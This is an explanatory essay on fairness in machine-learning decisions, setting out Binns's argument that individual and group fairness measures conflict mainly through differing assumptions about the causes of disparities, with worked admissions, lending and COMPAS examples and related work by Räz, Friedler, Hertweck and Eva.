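Parity held before the change and fails after it. The women lose more because 50 of them were at 0.5, compared with 20 of the men. Räz's general proof uses the same reasoning. If both groups have the same share of people above the range, and the target group has at least as many people at every score within the range, then the target group's average falls by at least as much as the other group's.

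A harsher version reverses the order within the range, so that someone who had 0.5 ends up below someone who had 0.4. This doubles the gap, and in the example the women's expected interviews would fall to 28 and the men's to 34. Checking for changes in the applicants' order would reveal this version but not the first, which never puts a lower scorer ahead of a higher one. Räz adds that the first version could also happen innocently, for example when an organisation sorts scores into risk bands.

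The strict condition limits the harm. The earthmover distance between these women and men is 0.12, so no rule that satisfies the condition can make their interview rates differ by more than 12 percentage points. If the two groups had identical distributions, this kind of manipulation could create no gap. Räz likewise finds that individual fairness protects well against such manipulation when the groups are similar, and less well when they are far apart.

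Publishing the metric would not prevent the manipulation, because the employer changes the rule, not the metric. Comparing interview rates would reveal it. Räz therefore recommends using individual fairness together with group measures, and in some settings also requiring a rule to preserve the order of applicants. Fleisher, too, wants individual fairness to be one tool among several. A breach is evidence that a system is unfair. Compliance is evidence that it is fair, but the results of other tests can outweigh that evidence.

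A dishonest choice of metric could remove even the limit on harm. Räz considers a metric that puts any two people at distance 1 unless their records are identical. If the records include something unique, such as a fingerprint or a full DNA sequence, then any two people are at distance 1, and every rule satisfies the strict condition. Publishing the metric does help here, because readers could see that no two people count as similar under it.

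## Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent

Binns bases his argument on the fact that every similarity metric depends on someone's judgement about which people are alike. He objects to the many technical papers that assume individual and group fairness conflict and then look for the best compromise between them. The numbered steps below set out his argument.

1. If individual and group fairness conflicted in principle, each would have to rest on a principle that the other could not serve. The candidates are consistency, egalitarianism and individual justice.
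2. Consistency means treating like cases alike. It does not settle which likenesses count, so it cannot favour either kind of measure.
3. Egalitarian concerns, such as the concern that nobody should lose out through bad luck, fit into either kind of measure.
4. Individual justice supports neither kind, because even an individually fair model judges people by others who share their features.
5. Therefore individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle.
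6. In practice, each family contains a measure to suit each assumption about why groups differ.
7. Therefore, when an individual measure conflicts with a group measure, the usual cause is that they rest on different assumptions. The choice of assumption matters more than the choice of family.

Binns took the candidate principles in step 1 from brief remarks in early papers on machine learning, and he acknowledges that his selection is partial. If someone found another principle that only one kind of measure could serve, the question would be open again.

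### Consistency

Individual fairness closely resembles the principle of treating like cases alike, which goes back to Aristotle. Under this principle, judges should normally decide identical cases the same way. Binns mentions two accounts of how they could do this. The constitutional theorist Albert Venn Dicey wanted judges to apply fixed rules. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin allowed them more freedom to interpret rules and principles, but still expected them to reach a single answer.

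Consistency doesn't by itself favor individual fairness over demographic parity, because it requires treating like cases alike without settling which facts make cases alike. The college's parity rule admits applicants from group A with 1400 and refuses applicants from group B with the same score. These applicants are alike only if the college leaves their group out of the comparison, and Binns asks what justifies leaving it out. If the college counts group membership, or the schooling that goes with it, then the parity rule treats like cases alike. The common rule doesn't, because it treats an applicant from A with 1400 differently from an applicant from B with 1500, even though the two now count as alike.

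Binns adds that trained models generally give the same output for the same input. In this limited sense, group-fair and individually fair models are equally consistent. The point applies less well to the formal definition of individual fairness than he suggests, because that definition allows lotteries, in which people with identical inputs can receive different outcomes.

### Luck egalitarianism

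Egalitarian theories offer reasons for counting some similarities between people and ignoring others. Binns concentrates on luck egalitarianism, which holds that it is unjust for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, but not when the cause is a free choice with foreseeable consequences or a risk they knowingly took. If two applicants both scored 1300, one because her parents couldn't afford test tuition and the other because he chose not to revise, a luck egalitarian would want the college to make allowances for her but not for him.

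Nobody chooses their sex or race, so luck egalitarianism seems to lead directly to group fairness. If the whole difference between two groups' scores comes from circumstances outside their members' control, equal selection rates are a simple way to keep that difference from affecting admissions.

But the same concern can also shape a similarity metric. In Binns's example, two people have the same exam score, but one took the exam in a second language. The metric could treat that person as better qualified, because earning the same score in a second language is evidence of greater overall competence or effort. Suppose the college decides that taking the exam in a second language lowers an applicant's score by 50 points, and that this affected 40% of group A and 10% of group B. Giving those applicants 50 points back raises A's average by 20 points and B's by 5, so the gap between the groups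 shrinks from 100 points to 85. The metric doesn't use group membership, so applicants from B who took the exam in a second language benefit too.

Binns goes further and suggests that consistency and egalitarianism imply each other. If luck should make no difference, then two people who made the same choices should receive the same treatment, so egalitarianism clearly implies consistency when similarity is defined by choice. The case that consistency implies egalitarianism is weaker. A college that admitted only people with surnames from A to M would treat like cases alike if similarity were defined by surname, but egalitarians would object. Binns writes that it "makes sense" to include egalitarian concerns when defining similarity, and his argument requires only this weaker claim.

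Egalitarians disagree about what counts as luck. Some regard natural talent as luck and think nobody should gain an advantage from it, while others would let talented people keep the rewards. Critics of the distinction between luck and choice point to people who give up a lucrative career to help others. They chose freely, but it seems wrong to leave them much worse off for it. Other critics doubt that a decision-maker could find any feature that oppressive social structures have not affected.

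The sides in these disputes don't correspond to individual and group measures. Binns describes a proposal by Hoda Heidari and colleagues to sort features into "circumstance", for which people are not responsible, and "effort", for which they are. A college that reclassified talent from one to the other would have to change its similarity metric, and would have the same reason to reconsider its target for selection rates. Dwork and colleagues quote a similar point from the economist Caterina Calsamiglia, who says philosophers agree that a person's well-being should not depend on irrelevant characteristics and differ mainly over which ones are irrelevant.

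### Individual justice

A defender of individual fairness could reply that it treats people as individuals, whereas group measures treat them as members of a category. This reply relies on the principle of individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should judge a person on their own case and not by generalising from others.

This idea also has roots in Aristotle, who held that general rules cannot correctly cover some matters, including human behaviour. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls it individualised or particularised justice. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Binns also quotes the US Supreme Court case *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000) on respect for "the unique personality each of us possesses".

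An individually fair model doesn't provide this. Suppose two applicants to the college have identical records and scores of 1300, but one of them nursed a dying parent in the months before the test. Someone who read her letter explaining this might admit her. A model with no field for such events cannot take them into account. If the metric puts the two applicants at distance 0, the Lipschitz condition requires the college to give them the same chance of admission. Individual fairness and individual justice therefore conflict in this case.

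The college could add a field for caring responsibilities, but the model would then judge her by how earlier applicants with the same entry turned out, which is still a generalisation from other people. With more fields, fewer applicants share each record, but the prediction still comes from them or from people with similar records. Binns therefore regards individual fairness as close to a form of group generalisation, where each group is the people at one point on the metric.

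The man who didn't get an interview in Binns's opening example can't rely on individual justice either. His complaint is about consistency, because it compares him with other applicants. A complaint based on individual justice would be that the employer never considered what was particular to him, and the women who got interviews could make the same complaint.

Some organisations have a member of staff review the model's output, partly to weigh facts that the model does not use. Binns mentions this practice but also refers to doubts about how well it works. He concludes that an organisation whose real aim is to treat people as individuals should perhaps reconsider using machine learning for the decision.

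### Two assumptions about why groups differ

The practical half of the argument resembles earlier work by Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the proxies it records. A college may want students with grit, but it can record only something like their answers to a questionnaire. An employer may want people who know the job, but it records their years of experience. Friedler and colleagues call the qualities the construct space and the proxies the observed space.

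The outcome a model is trained to predict can also be a proxy for the one that matters. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* gives the example of a university that wants its students to succeed but trains its model on whether they graduate within six years.

Nobody can observe the construct space, so a decision-maker has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues call such assumptions worldviews and describe two.

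"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the records accurately reflect how people differ in their true qualities. Formally, the distance between any two people in the records is within a small amount ε of the distance between their true qualities.

"We're all equal" is the assumption that the groups barely differ in the qualities that matter. Formally, the earthmover distance between any two groups in the construct space is less than some small ε.

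Both assumptions can be true if the recorded groups are nearly the same. If both held with ε = 0.01, the earthmover distance between the groups' recorded scores would have to be less than 0.02. In the college it is 0.25, so the college has to give up at least one of the assumptions, and perhaps both. For example, applicants from A might really be 40 points behind on average, with a biased test adding the other 60 points of the gap. Binns mentions in a footnote that a disadvantaged group might even be better qualified than everyone else once a decision-maker has allowed for all the bias.

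"We're all equal" can be a factual claim or a moral one. On the factual reading, the groups have the same abilities, and the records distort them. On the moral reading, the groups may differ in what they can do now, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the cause lies outside their members' control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues use the same mathematics for both readings.

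The facts about the groups don't always determine which worldview fits, because the choice can also depend on what the decision-maker is selecting for. A college that wants the students who have achieved most by the time of admission could accept its test as accurate, even if it knows that applicants from A went to worse schools. A college that knows the same facts but wants the students with the most innate potential would have reason to distrust the scores.

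Friedler and colleagues link each worldview to one family of measures. They argue that only individual fairness mechanisms achieve fairness under "what you see is what you get", and that only group mechanisms avoid discrimination if the records contain structural bias. Binns reaches a different conclusion, and he incorrectly writes that Friedler and colleagues do not address how worldviews relate to the two families.

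The difference comes from their definitions. In their framework, an individual fairness mechanism compares people by their distance in the records, so it always uses a raw metric. They place Dwork and colleagues under "what you see is what you get" because the true metric is otherwise unknowable, unless someone supplies the link between true qualities and records. A group-adjusted metric is an attempt to supply that link. The college's 100-point adjustment, for instance, is an estimate of how much the records understate group A. Once Binns allows such metrics, each family has a measure for each worldview:

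| Assumption about the disparity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Raw metric | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Group-adjusted metric | Demographic parity |

Binns allows the first row to cover morally benign causes besides personal choices. He describes the two assumptions as the ends of a spectrum, so a decision-maker may believe that a disparity is partly unjust. He also accepts that the second assumption could justify group measures other than parity, such as equal error rates.

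### The lending example

In Binns's second example, a bank's records show that men have repaid loans more often than women. He based the example on the German Credit dataset, in which he reports an 11% disparity to women's disadvantage. The figures below are invented to show how the bank's assumption affects its decisions. The bank has money for 110 loans and judges applicants by their number of recorded late payments. In the past, men and women with the same number of late payments repaid at the same rate.

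| Late payments on record | Past repayment rate | Applicants (men / women) | Loans if the disparity is benign (men / women) | Loans if it is unjust (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 |
| 1 | 90% | 30 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 15 / 40 |
| 2 | 80% | 20 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 15 |
| 3 | 60% | 10 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 0 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | | 100 / 100 | 70 / 40 | 55 / 55 |

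At these rates, the bank would expect 87 of the men and 76 of the women to repay.

Suppose the bank looks into the disparity and finds no sign of injustice, which Binns calls perhaps implausible. The bank could adopt individual fairness with a raw metric, on which a man and a woman with one late payment each are at distance 0, and lend to both. Or it could adopt equal calibration, a group measure. If everyone with one late payment gets a score of 0.9, then 27 of the 30 men and 36 of the 40 women with that score would be expected to repay, which is 90% of each group. Both measures allow the same 110 loans, even though 70% of the men but only 40% of the women get one.

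Now suppose the bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. It concludes that these causes explain the whole disparity and that counting them against women would be unfair. It could adopt a group-adjusted metric that takes one late payment off every woman's record, so that a woman with two late payments counts as similar to a man with one. The bank lends to the 80 people with no late payments after the adjustment, which leaves 30 loans for the 60 people with one, so each of those 60 has a 50% chance. On average, 55 men and 55 women get loans. If the bank had instead adopted demographic parity and taken the best applicants of each sex, it would have made the same loans.

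Under this second assumption, a man with one late payment may lose the draw while a woman with two wins it. He can object that a less qualified woman got the loan instead of him, and Binns points out that he could make this objection whether the bank had chosen the individual or the group measure. Individual fairness appealed to people because it seemed to rule out such cases, but it doesn't rule them out once the metric accounts for structural disadvantage.

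The bank's two findings also correspond to different readings of "we're all equal". The clerks' leniency distorted the records, so a woman with two late payments may be as reliable as a man with one. The unpredictable expenses, however, are real and may make some women more likely to miss payments in future. If the past repayment rates are accurate, the bank can expect 99.5 of its 110 borrowers to repay after the adjustment, down from 101. It would be accepting this small loss for the sake of fairness.

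### How the sides change

The textbook conflict is between individual fairness and demographic parity. In the table of four measures, individual fairness with the raw metric is in the top row, for benign causes, and demographic parity is in the bottom row, for structural injustice, so they rest on different assumptions. The other two measures conflict just as much, although in that pair the individual measure is in the row for structural injustice and the group measure is in the row for benign causes.

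In the bank example, a group-adjusted metric requires a man with one late payment and a woman with two to get the same score. In the bank's records, 90% of men like him repaid, but only 80% of women like her did. If both score 0.9, the score is accurate for the men and too high for the women. Giving everyone the same score wouldn't solve this, because 87% of all the men and 76% of all the women repay. No score in this example can satisfy the adjusted metric and be accurate for both groups. The metric always gives women the same score as men with one fewer late payment, so the men with any given score repay at a higher rate than the women.

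| | Equal calibration | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw metric | Compatible | Conflict |
| Group-adjusted metric | Conflict | Compatible |

Every cell pairs an individual measure with a group measure, but only the pairs with different assumptions conflict. In this example, a fixed adjustment makes the groups identical, and past repayment rates are the same for both sexes at each level. Real data would rarely fit so well, but one compatible pair is enough to show that the two kinds of measure don't conflict simply because one concerns individuals and the other groups.

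### A conflict inside the group family

Measures from the same family can also conflict. Binns's example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted medium and high scores as higher-risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
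|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher-risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those labelled higher-risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share labelled higher-risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share labelled low-risk | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe's defence rested on the similar shares of 63% and 59%, and ProPublica's criticism on the gap between 45% and 23%.

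Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof that no calibrated score could have avoided some imbalance. If scores match the real reoffending rates in each group, the average score in a group must equal its base rate p. Let a be the average score among people who reoffend and b the average among people who don't. Then

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, so b = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − a).

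Here 1 − a is how far the scores of reoffenders fall short of 1, and b is how far the scores of everyone else exceed 0. On a graph of b against 1 − a, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, and the base rate determines its slope. Lines with different slopes meet only at the origin, where a = 1 and b = 0 and prediction is perfect. So if the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a and b can't both be the same in the two groups.

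Suppose that, with the Broward County base rates, reoffenders of both races have an average score of 0.70. Black defendants who do not reoffend must then average about 0.31, and white ones about 0.19. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all the conditions even approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

Binns describes the result as showing that equal false positive rates and equal calibration are incompatible. This is slightly too strong, because a tool can sometimes achieve both if false negative rates differ between groups. Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS could have lowered the false positive rate for black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping the reoffending rate among people labelled high-risk equal across the two groups, only by labelling about 70% of black reoffenders low-risk, compared with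 the actual 28%. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let the reoffending rate among people labelled high-risk differ between groups, for example by setting separate cut-offs.

Pleiss and colleagues describe another way to equalise one type of error while keeping the scores calibrated. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in the group with fewer errors by that group's base rate. In the example with averages of 0.31 and 0.19, about 61% of white defendants would get a score of 0.39 whatever their record. This raises the average for white defendants who do not reoffend to 0.31, but lowers the average for white reoffenders from 0.70 to 0.51. Two white defendants with identical records could get different scores by chance. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to this, especially in criminal justice. They prove that no calibrated method can do better unless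 the original predictions are more accurate.

Binns treats COMPAS like the bank example. He takes equal false positive rates to reflect an assumption that structural bias causes the disparity, and equal calibration to reflect an assumption that the disparity is benign. Both measures compare groups, so the distinction between individual and group fairness can't explain the dispute. ProPublica instead attributed the dispute to perspective, since the tool looked fair to the judges who used it but not to the defendants it wrongly classed as future criminals. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* also questions Binns's pairing and argues that equalised odds, rather than calibration, suits the view that records are accurate.

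### What Binns does and does not claim

Binns accepts that a decision-maker can't satisfy every measure at once, because a raw metric conflicts with demographic parity and a group-adjusted metric conflicts with equal calibration. He makes a qualified claim about the source of these conflicts. He expects "very few" situations in which an individual measure and a group measure both apply and still conflict, and he writes that there will "usually" be no need to set one against the other.

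Binns describes the two kinds of measure as different ways of reflecting the same moral and political concerns, but he does not claim that they are identical. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) summarizes his view as being that the philosophical ideas behind them "are actually the same", but he also insists on practical differences. He considers demographic parity easier to apply than individual fairness, and he thinks a decision-maker can easily justify it when using the difference in base rates as a rough measure of structural discrimination.

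He also accepts that the assumptions are contestable. It is hard to establish how much of a disparity comes from free choice rather than circumstance, and harder to agree on how far a bank or a college is responsible for correcting inequalities that began elsewhere. In his examples, he assumes that the organisation has a legitimate and accountable way to reach agreement. An applicant from group B who loses a place under an adjusted metric can still object, but Binns thinks the objection has to be to the college's worldview. If the college is right that the groups are equal, the applicant's better raw scores are not grounds for complaint.

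Finally, Binns adds that even an organisation that makes the right assumptions about discrimination, and builds them into its model competently and honestly, may have no legitimate claim to make such important decisions about people by algorithm. He suggests that in some cases the only viable choice may be to reject machine learning altogether. But if any uses of machine learning are legitimate, the people who set the fairness constraints can't avoid making assumptions that others will dispute.

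## What conflict remains after Binns's argument

Binns matches fairness measures to assumptions at two extremes, where disadvantage explains either all of a disparity or none of it. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* describes both extremes as unlikely in practice. In Binns's own example, an admissions panel decides that adversity is "largely" responsible for the gap in test scores, but he offers the panel demographic parity, which corrects the whole gap as if adversity explained all of it.

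### When disadvantage explains half the gap

Suppose the college finds that disadvantage accounts for 50 points of the 100-point gap between its two groups, and applicants' own choices account for the rest. It adds 50 points to every score from group A before comparing applicants. The earthmover distance between the groups falls from 0.25 to 0.125, so a rule that meets the strict Lipschitz condition can still leave the selection rates 12.5 percentage points apart. One such rule selects each applicant with probability (adjusted score − 1200)/400.

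| Position within the group | Applicants in each group | Chance in group A | Chance in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 10 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Second | 20 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Third | 30 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Expected admissions | | 37.5 | 50 |

The college could reach parity by adding another 50 points to A's scores. But if the test also gave scores between the hundreds, an applicant from A with 1400 would then have a 75% chance of admission and one from B with 1450 would have a 62.5% chance, although the college considers them equally good. Parity and individual fairness conflict here even though the college based its metric on a stated view of the causes.

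Binns's best reply is that parity is the wrong group measure for this view. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* supplies a better one. It assumes that a fraction α of the recorded disparity is real, and requires that

gap in selection rates ≤ α × gap in recorded outcomes.

If 60% of B and 40% of A graduate on time, and half of that difference is real, the selection rates may differ by up to 10 percentage points. Setting α to 0 gives demographic parity. The paper also calculates that if the true α is 0.5 and the college enforces full parity, its decisions can match the quality it cares about in at most 95% of cases, averaged over the two groups. If the college sets α too high, it may turn a small real difference into a larger difference in admissions.

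For numerical scores, the corresponding limit is α times the earthmover distance times the rate at which the chance of selection rises with true quality. In the college this is 0.5 × 0.25 × 1, or 0.125 again. An auditor can't normally use this version as a test, because nobody observes true quality. The college can use it only because it claims to know each applicant's true quality, which it takes to be the score plus 50 points for A.

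Binns's scheme therefore extends to mixed cases by partly adjusting the metric for individuals and tolerating some gap between groups. Strict demographic parity allows no gap, so it will tend to conflict with a correctly adjusted metric wherever disadvantage explains most, but not all, of the difference between groups.

### When the records are accurate

There is also a problem at the benign end of the spectrum, where Binns pairs the raw metric with equal calibration. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* bases its objection to this pairing on a test of whether a system amplifies a disparity. A system does so when its decisions differ between groups by more than the groups differ in the quality that matters.

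Calibrated scores can fail this test badly once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men would repay a loan. A model gives every woman a score of 0.50. It gives 0 to two men who would not repay and 0.51 to the other 98 men. Of those 98, 50 (51%) would repay. The scores are calibrated, but a cut-off at 0.505 accepts 98 men and no women.

The earlier bank example has a milder version of this problem. With the raw metric, the bank treated people with identical records identically, but its lending rates for men and women differed by 30 percentage points, nearly three times the 11-point difference in their expected repayment rates.

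The paper prefers equalised odds because of a proof that it prevents amplification when the records are accurate. But if equalised odds were put into Binns's table, it would not match the raw metric. Among applicants who would repay, the bank lends to about 75% of the men and 47% of the women, so its rule fails equalised odds.

Binns could keep calibration and reject the test. The gap in lending is so wide because the bank has money for only 110 loans and gives them to the safest applicants. The bank may be entitled to do this, but that depends on what it owes its applicants and doesn't follow from the accuracy of the records. Two people who believe the records are accurate can still disagree about whether a rule should treat equal records equally or keep the difference in lending in proportion to the difference in repayment.

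### One adjustment for a varied group

A group-adjusted metric gives every member of a group the same credit. Suppose that 60% of applicants in group A and 10% in group B went to badly funded schools, which lowered each of their scores by 200 points. The average loss is then 120 points in A and 20 in B, which accounts for the whole 100-point gap between the groups. The table compares a flat credit for group A with a credit for attending a badly funded school, for applicants who all scored 1400.

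| Applicant | Share of the group | Score with a flat credit | Score with a schooling credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, badly funded school | 60% | 1500 | 1600 |
| A, well-funded school | 40% | 1500 | 1400 |
| B, badly funded school | 10% | 1400 | 1600 |
| B, well-funded school | 90% | 1400 | 1400 |

Although the flat credit is right on average, members of A receive it even if they lost nothing, and members of B do not receive it even if they lost as much as anyone, for example by attending a bad school.

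Binns can answer this objection with his other kind of metric, which adjusts for a person's own circumstances, such as taking an exam in a second language. A metric based on schooling does the same. The objection therefore applies to the group-adjusted metric in his table but not to his wider argument. A college without records of schooling may have to fall back on the flat credit, which Binns describes as a "rough consensus" about how disadvantaged a group is.

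Under the finer metric, a parity rule can also treat similar applicants from the same group differently. An applicant from A with 1300 and a bad school now counts as equal to one from A with 1500 and a good school. A parity rule that ranks A's applicants by raw score, with a cut-off at 1400, admits the second and refuses the first. Comparing A with B would not reveal this difference in treatment. The college can correct it by ranking applicants within each group by adjusted score, so the two requirements are compatible here.

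Demographic parity and individual fairness may still conflict. The schooling credit makes the groups' average scores equal, but selection rates depend on the whole distribution of scores. If the adjusted scores are more spread out in A than in B, a single cut-off will usually select different shares of the two groups. The college must then either accept that difference or treat some applicants differently even though they are equal under its own metric.

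### Biased records and reduced abilities

Binns's second assumption, that unjust structures cause a disparity, covers two different kinds of cause in his lending example. The clerks' leniency towards men only distorted the records, but the costs of single parenthood may actually make repayment harder for women.

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities the person has developed by the time of the decision, and the recorded evidence of those abilities. Measurement bias distorts the record of a person's abilities. What they call life's bias acts earlier, when such things as schools, family income and stereotypes affect how far people develop their potential. Groups can therefore have equal potential but unequal abilities.

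The distinction matters most when the college asks what it would give up to achieve parity. If a biased test accounts for the whole 100-point gap, adding 100 points to A's scores makes them more accurate, and anyone who wants the ablest students should welcome it. But if bad schools left applicants from A knowing less mathematics, the choice of metric depends on what the college is selecting for. A committee member who wants students who can follow the current first-year engineering course would favour the raw metric, even if she considers the gap unjust. Binns's table omits her position because it links that metric to the belief that the disparity is benign.

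Hertweck and colleagues then test the rule that seems to follow from views like Binns's. The rule calls for parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either measurement bias or an unjust form of life's bias has caused the difference between them. They give a counterexample to each direction of the rule.

In the first example, a painful congenital disorder shortens lives. Everyone starts with the same risk, but discrimination has left many mothers in the green group poor and living near factories whose pollution raises the risk. A therapy before birth cures the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month. Suppose a perfectly accurate test finds 30 cases in 1,000 green pregnancies and 10 in 1,000 orange ones. Treating exactly those cases violates parity. Treating 20 in each group would satisfy it, but 10 green children would keep the disorder and 10 healthy orange children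 would get migraines without any benefit.

Although an injustice caused the disparity, nobody has reason to object to the accurate decisions, because each person affected is best off with an accurate decision. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this differs from the usual argument that parity lowers total welfare, since accurate decisions here don't require anyone to lose for the sake of others.

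One objection is that most applicants for a loan or a college place want it, whereas healthy people don't want this therapy. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a place at a university that is too demanding can also do harm, as can parole for someone who then reoffends. This is true of some applicants, but the college also has fewer places than people who would benefit from one. When places are scarce, someone always has a reason to prefer a different decision. The counterexample is convincing for treatments available to everyone who needs them, but it doesn't show much about competitive selection.

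The example of the green children does break the link between an unjust cause and the measures in Binns's second row. It would be absurd for an adjusted metric to discount these children's disorder because injustice caused it. The right metric compares the children's actual medical condition. The individual and group measures in that row agree here, and both are wrong.

In the second counterexample, drones rescue people after a flood. Orange people mostly live in the crowded city and green people in the suburbs, where each flight saves fewer lives. A program that maximises the number of rescues makes an orange person perhaps ten times as likely to be saved as a green person. Hertweck and colleagues argue for parity here, even if the groups live apart because of a mild innate preference for neighbours like themselves and nobody suffered an injustice. They consider this example less secure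 than the first, and accept that a sound procedure would compromise between parity and the number of lives saved.

The flood case is less of a problem for Binns's argument than it appears. Everyone in the flood needs rescuing equally, so a metric based on need puts any two people at distance 0. The Lipschitz condition then requires that everyone have the same chance of rescue, which also produces demographic parity. Individual and group fairness therefore agree, and both conflict with efficiency.

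Binns can account for the two cases if his table is only a starting point. In his conclusion, he asks about the purpose of a system as well as the causes of the disparity. But he would then have to use the purpose to settle much of what the table settles by cause.

### Aims that concern the group as a whole

Some reasons for wanting a certain mix of people have little to do with what applicants deserve. A college may want students from both groups to study together, partly for the benefit of people who never applied. A city may want its police force to include officers from each of its communities.

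Suppose an applicant from A and one from B have the same marks in the police entrance test. If the force has no officers from A, the city has a reason to prefer the first applicant. If half the force already comes from A, that reason disappears. A similarity metric gives the two applicants the same distance from each other regardless of whom else the city has hired. This helps explain why *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* holds that adequate representation of a group cannot be expressed as a quality of individuals.

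A defender of Binns could count some of the benefits as qualifications. Knowing a neighbourhood or speaking its language makes someone a better officer there, and a metric can include both. Some applicants from B would have these skills too. But these skills don't capture the value of representation itself, which depends on the make-up of the whole force. If the city revised the metric after every appointment to account for that, it would be choosing distances to reach a target, and the metric would add no independent reason for the result.

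Binns admits that he considered only some of the possible principles. Another is representation, which group measures can serve but comparisons between pairs of individuals cannot. Here the conflict is one of principle, and how often it arises depends on the field. Representation matters for juries, legislatures and police forces, but hardly anyone thinks a bank's borrowers should be a representative group.

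Representation doesn't always support demographic parity either. Suppose the city's population is half A and half B, but 100 people from A and 300 from B apply for 40 posts. Equal selection rates would produce 10 officers from A and 30 from B. Matching the population would require selecting 20 from each group, which is 20% of A's applicants and under 7% of B's.

### Disagreement about causes

After Binns's argument, the conflict seems to lie in the assumptions behind the measures rather than in the measures themselves. Even if a decision-maker wants only to correct for disadvantage, people will disagree about how much there is to correct. Suppose one member of the admissions committee attributes 20 of the 100 points to disadvantage and another attributes 80. The strict Lipschitz condition would allow a gap in selection rates of up to 20 percentage points under the first estimate and up to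 5 under the second.

Evidence can settle some of this. If applicants from A regularly do better in college than their scores predicted, the test probably understates their ability. But the college results may be biased too. For example, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* mentions students who take longer than six years to graduate and still succeed. It leaves the value of α to "social research and public dialogue".

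People can agree on what causes a disparity and still disagree about whether it is unjust, so dialogue has to do more than fill gaps in the research. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents reading to their children at bedtime. If this is more common in one culture and raises later test scores, a luck egalitarian may want to correct for it, since no child chose their parents. Others think such reading is never unjust. John Rawls's theory of justice permits some inequalities that come from natural talent, provided they benefit the worst off.

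Moving the conflict is still useful. In the earlier example of training with two penalties, weights of 10 and 10 closed 49% of the gap between the college's groups. A committee that attributes half the gap to disadvantage would make almost the same correction, but unlike a committee that only chose weights, it can explain the correction to a rejected applicant and knows what evidence would change its mind.

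Uncertainty about causes also gives the trade-off papers a better defence than Binns allows. Suppose the college thinks there is a probability q that disadvantage explains the whole gap, and otherwise that it explains none. Let c be the share of the gap that it closes. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the expected harm is

q × (1 − c)² + (1 − q) × c²,

which is lowest when c = q. A college that is 70% sure would close 70 of the 100 points. Apart from the prediction error, this is the same formula as training with a group penalty of weight q and an individual penalty of weight 1 − q. A compromise between the two measures can thus be a sensible hedge between two assumptions, as long as the weights come from a judgement about their probability.

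### Whether the two families differ in kind

A criterion called base rate tracking gives some mathematical support to Binns's view that both families express the same moral concerns. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, defines it as follows:

difference in average scores = difference in base rates.

The base rates in the COMPAS data are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The criterion would therefore require their average risk scores to differ by 12 percentage points, whereas demographic parity would allow no difference.

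Eva splits the equation into two inequalities. The first requires the groups' average scores to differ by no more than their base rates. This is the Lipschitz condition applied to groups instead of individuals, since it caps the difference in treatment at the difference between those treated. The second requires the average scores to differ by at least as much as the base rates. Applied to individuals, it would require treating different people differently, which would rule out giving everyone the same chance.

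In the bank example, the strict Lipschitz condition and base rate tracking set the same limit on how much the average scores of men and women can differ. If the distance between two applicants is the difference between the past repayment rates of people with their records, the earthmover distance between the men and the women is 0.11. The Lipschitz condition therefore allows a difference of at most 11 percentage points. Base rate tracking does too, because the base rates are 87% and 76%. In general, the Lipschitz condition can allow a larger difference than base rate tracking, since two groups may have equal base rates but differ in how their members are distributed.

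Eva thinks group criteria are better than individual ones, because base rates provide a clear measure of how similar two groups are, while nobody has a principled way to measure the similarity of individuals. One could weight features by how well they predict the outcome, but several equally accurate models may rely on different features, and each would produce a different metric. The model that supplies the metric might also be unfair, and checking it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric.

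Relying on base rates avoids these difficulties only by assuming that recorded outcomes are accurate. If unequal policing inflates one group's recorded reoffending rate, scores that track that rate will also be too high. Eva also considers cases where the rates are accurate but injustice made them unequal. He suggests that an algorithm might fairly report the higher risk while the people who act on its scores give the disadvantaged group preferential treatment. Those people would then have to consider why the groups differ. This fits Binns's view that assumptions about causes matter more than the choice between individual and group fairness.

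A wrong done to one person is a harder case for that view. Suppose a model swaps the scores of a well-qualified woman, who should have 0.9, and a poorly qualified woman, who should have 0.2. The women's average stays the same, so the swap doesn't affect base rate tracking. Eva concedes this but replies that the swap isn't unfair to women as a group. He adds that error rates and calibration would reveal the problem if it happened to many people. But one swap among thousands of people would barely change those measures, and the well-qualified woman would lose as much as she would if there were many swaps.

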